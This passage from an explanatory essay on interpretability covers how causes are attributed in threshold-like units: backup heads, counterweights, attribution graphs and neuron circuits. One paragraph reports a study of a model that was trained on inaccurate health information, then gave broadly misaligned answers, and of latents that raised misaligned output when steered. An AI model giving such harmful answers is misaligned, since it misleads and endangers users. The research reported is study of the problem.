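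*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in GPT-2 small with a sentence about Mary and John like the one above. Three heads, called name movers, help produce the correct name. The researchers measure the model's preference as the difference between its *logits* for the two names. Logits are the scores the model gives possible next words before converting them to probabilities. The difference is normally 2.57, and removing all three name movers changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

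Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method measures each head's effect with and without the name movers, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking takes 284 runs, two for each of the 141 remaining heads and two more for comparison.

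This takes far less computation than testing half a million groups, but it works only if the researcher removes the right components first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than chance. The same problem arises with the unit that has five inputs and a threshold of 3. After we remove one input, none of the remaining four is decisive. After we remove two, each of the remaining three is decisive. After we remove three, the unit is silent and removing more has no effect.

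The backups resemble the goat that waits on the jetty and boards the tight boat only if the mouse does not. Under Halpern's definition, we hold the goat ashore while we remove the mouse. In a very similar test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but kept the original outputs of the backup heads they had found, and the margin fell sharply. By Halpern's standard, this is good evidence that the name movers helped to cause the original answer, even though removing them alone made little difference.

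Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that some components constantly push against others, in proportion to the strength of the signal they receive, and that no backup switches on. Suppose a component adds 10 to the margin and an opposing component, or *counterweight*, subtracts 7, for a net effect of 3. If we remove the first component, the counterweight has nothing left to oppose, so the margin falls by only 3. A researcher who expected a fall of 10 might conclude that a backup had supplied the missing 7, when the counterweight had merely stopped subtracting it.

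A single deletion can't distinguish these explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons while measuring the contributions of 81 directions, mostly individual neurons, later in the networks. A dormant backup should start contributing only when the signal falls to some level.

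Instead, 68 of the 81 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response's range. The responses levelled off beyond the natural range of signals. In GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names, seven of the ten heads the experiment could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

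This is strong evidence for counterweights, although it doesn't rule out backups elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and found that the rest of the network raised the margin by 0.97 logits, partly offsetting the loss. Of this, 0.51 logits came from heads and layers outside the group already known to suppress the word the model is about to predict. The 0.51 logits are a net total, so they could include both backups and further counterweights.

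What a small result means depends on which explanation is correct. If a backup took over, the fall of 0.28 greatly understates what the name movers did in the original run. If a counterweight relaxed, the small fall may accurately measure what the name movers and the counterweight contributed together, and the larger direct contribution is misleading.

### Dividing a feature's load

Researchers can also divide each unit's load among its inputs without removing anything. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this with *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a set of new units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of a model's layers of neurons. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each word.

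The features have an explicit threshold, in the form of a function called JumpReLU:

output = load if load ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary ReLU outputs only the excess over the threshold, whereas JumpReLU outputs the whole sum once it crosses the threshold. If the weak boat followed the JumpReLU rule, it would take on 15 buckets of water with all five animals aboard and 10 without the cow. Without the cow and the sheep, it would take on none, because the load of 8 would be below the threshold.

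An attribution graph has a node for each active feature. The number on the arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's output multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the factors that rescale values between layers and how much each attention head attends to each word. The numbers on the arrows into a feature then add up exactly to its load.

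For both boats, the arrows would be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in proportion to weight. The threshold doesn't affect them, so they can't explain why the load was enough to cross it. With JumpReLU and everyone aboard, both boats take on 15 buckets. Removing the mouse reduces this to 14 in the weak boat, matching its arrow of 1, but to 0 in the tight boat. Adding each feature's surplus to the graph, as a single number, could remove this ambiguity.

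The graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which make it more likely to reply that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A researcher explaining why the model invented an answer may need to know what kept the "can't answer" features below their thresholds, but the graph has no nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active. For a single inhibitory input, this means checking whether removing it would raise the load by at least the shortfall.

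An attribution graph that holds attention fixed can leave out the main cause. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model may well continue with "Sally". The graph traces this output back to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. Across many features, one feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over several layers.

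In several of these checks, the researchers reversed a group of features, setting each to the negative of its original value. This is a larger change than removal. Reversing an input of weight w lowers the load by 2w, so a threshold unit's output changes when w is more than half the surplus. In the weak boat, where the surplus is 6, this test detects the cow and the donkey, neither of which passes the but-for test. Reversal can therefore detect inputs that removal would miss, but it doesn't show that removing any one of them would have kept the boat afloat.

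### Testing the attributions

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through a model's own neurons, because features that researchers have trained may not match the original model. Its method, RelP, uses gradients but treats some of the curved parts of the network as constants. For example, a Swish unit with k = 1 outputs its load multiplied by sigmoid(load). RelP calculates the sigmoid once and then holds it fixed.

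Suppose one input adds 3 to a unit's load and another subtracts 1. The load is 2, the sigmoid is 0.88, and the output is their product, 1.76. RelP attributes 2.64 to the first input and −0.88 to the second, which add up to the output. RelP avoids the vanishing gradients that occur where a curve is nearly flat, and it needs one backward pass, whereas the researchers used ten for integrated gradients. Like the attribution graphs, however, it leaves out how the inputs determine the sigmoid's value.

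Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They selected the neurons with the highest attributions and applied two tests to sentences they had held back:

1. Set all the other neurons to their average values. The model should still prefer the correct verb.
2. Set the selected neurons to their average values instead. The preference should disappear.

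About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Because the tests change whole groups, they can detect causes that single patches miss.

But a circuit can get a perfect score without including every cause. In the unit with five inputs and a threshold of 3, any three inputs would pass both tests, since those three are enough to make it fire and the other two are not. In the weak boat, the cow and the donkey would pass, and the circuit would leave out three animals that count as causes under Wright's test. Such omissions matter to someone who wants to know whether the model also relied on information it should have ignored, though not to someone who only wants to control the output.

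They also traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 neurons by hand from a circuit of 257 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Increasing or reducing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

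At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attributions to investigate why a model gave harmful answers. They worked with *latents*, which are learned features like those in attribution graphs. A typical set has 2 million latents, too many to remove one at a time, so they estimated the effect of setting each latent to its average value:

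change in loss ≈ −slope × (actual value − average value).

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give a particular answer, so a large positive estimate means that the latent made that answer more likely. The estimate assumes that the slope is roughly constant between the two values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the estimate is poor on the flat part of an S-shaped curve. The same flatness made the gradient for the overloaded boat almost zero.

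In one experiment, researchers used a model that had learned in training to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one acceptable and one misaligned answer in each pair. They chose the 100 latents whose attributions differed most between the two kinds of answer, and increased or suppressed each one. For comparison, they also tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour. The top latent, which they link to provocative language, produced a 53% increase in misaligned answers when they activated it in the well-behaved model.

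This check shows that attribution is a good way to choose latents that influence behaviour. It doesn't show which causes the method missed, because the researchers changed one latent at a time. A latent that matters only together with others would have little effect when steered alone, even if it were among the random latents they steered for comparison. Making a well-behaved model misbehave shows what a latent can do, which is weaker evidence about what caused the original answers.

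### Units that feed other units

Most examples so far involve a single unit, but many behaviours require several in sequence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that no feature that reads two numbers directly can respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. For the same reason, a single threshold unit could not work for the game with purple and yellow balls. Models that add numbers therefore need intermediate features, and a small change to one can affect everything after it.

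The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the best-known example of such a chain in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. One person has a threshold of 0, the next a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would start and nobody would follow.

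The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. An observer who saw only the outcomes might conclude that one crowd was violent and the other peaceful.

Every rioter adds 1 to the count, so a measure based on weights would treat them alike, even though their but-for effects differ greatly. If the person with threshold j stays at home, the people with lower thresholds riot and the chain stops there, which leaves j rioters. Removing the person with threshold 0 therefore prevents the riot, while removing the person with threshold 50 leaves 50 rioters and removing the person with threshold 99 leaves 99.

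Spare capacity removes these differences. Suppose the crowd instead has two people with each threshold from 0 to 49. All 100 still riot, but if any one person stays home, the other 99 riot anyway. So removing one person can prevent 100 people from rioting or only one, depending on the other people's thresholds. For the same reason, we can't judge the importance of a unit early in a network from its own connections alone.

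*Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (Brewster and Cluzel, 2026) studies how changes spread through simulated networks of 5,000 threshold units. The connections have random weights between −1 and 1, and a unit switches on when its load is positive and off when it is negative. Brewster and Cluzel show that the probability that flipping one input changes a unit's output is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the unit's number of inputs.

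We can see why by treating the load as a bell curve centred on the threshold. Each input is on half the time, and its squared weight averages 1/3, so the variance of the load is K/6. Flipping an input moves the load by 1/2 on average. The output changes only if the load was within that distance of the threshold on the correct side, which has a probability of about

½ × √(3 / (πK)).

With 12 inputs, this is about 14%. With 768 inputs, the number each neuron in GPT-2 small receives, it would be less than 2%. Trained weights are not random, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a single patch may so often appear to do nothing.

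Small effects on individual units can add up to a large effect on the network. If each unit also feeds about K others, and a flip changes each of them with probability of about 0.49/√K, one flip changes about 0.49 × √K units on average at the next step. This is more than 1 when K exceeds about 4.19, so changes tend to spread in a densely connected network even though each unit is less sensitive to any single input.

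Brewster and Cluzel then asked whether an observer could tell from a few units which disturbance had affected the network. They created ten disturbances, each of which changed the outgoing connections of 50 units. Using panels of eight units chosen by a search algorithm, they could identify the disturbance, or its absence, 94% of the time, even when trials began from random states. Panels of the eight most sensitive units gave 70% accuracy, compared with one in eleven for guessing.

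Nearly all the best panels included at least one *dormant* unit, which responded strongly to a few disturbances and hardly at all to the others. When every trial began from the same state, removing a dormant unit lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points if the panel was full, but by 6 points if a more responsive unit had already been removed. As with the backup heads, the unit's importance became clear only once another component was missing. The result also suggests that the pattern across several units can identify a cause even though a single all-or-nothing outcome carries too little information to do so. These were simulations of random networks, so eight neurons may not do as well in a language model.

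### Does the problem fade with graded units?

Someone who works with language models could object that the models' units are graded, so patching misses causes mostly in toy examples. When a ReLU is well above its threshold, removing an input of weight w reduces the output by exactly w. Similarly, in the version of the weak boat that takes on water gradually, removing any of the five animals has a visible effect. Patching one input at a time would then be enough.

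Many of the sharp thresholds researchers encounter also come from how they measure the output. Suppose five components add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a model's score for "Rome", and "Paris" has a score of 9. Removing any one component leaves "Rome" with the higher score, so a test that records only the top answer detects no change, even though the difference between the scores falls by exactly what that component contributed.

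Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring that difference because, they report, most effects of patching add up in logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A measure based on the top answer can also give all the credit to the component that pushes the score over the threshold, even though other components contributed to the score.

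So the objection is right about ReLU units above their thresholds, and is a good reason to prefer graded measurements, but it doesn't apply to units that level off. Attention heads, for example, use a function called softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. If a head scores one word 6 points above the only other word, the first word gets 99.8% of the attention. Removing an input that supplied 2 of those points reduces this only to 98.2%. The inputs become harder to detect as the head moves away from evenly divided attention.

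Even ReLUs can level off in combination. The OR gate that Chen and colleagues built from a ReLU outputs 1 with one input or both, so removing either one when both are present does nothing. They found that ADDER gates contributed much more to the output of GPT-2 small than AND or OR gates, which supports the objection. But the search that went through connections in order found about as many AND and OR connections as ADDER ones, and it would misclassify some units with intermediate thresholds as ADDER.

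The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues measured also support the objection, at least for signals of ordinary strength. The strongest evidence against it comes from the name movers and their backups. Gong and colleagues measured the margin in logits, where effects should add up, but removing them together still did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the redundancy remained even with a graded measurement.

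JumpReLU features have hard thresholds, so an attribution graph can introduce a sharp step where the original model has a smooth bend. Researchers can measure how serious this problem is without any patching, because they know each feature's load and threshold. If a feature's surplus is larger than any of its incoming arrows on most prompts, removing one input will usually change its output by the amount on the arrow. If the surplus is often smaller than a typical arrow, many of those inputs, like the mouse in the tight boat, affect the output far more than their arrows suggest.
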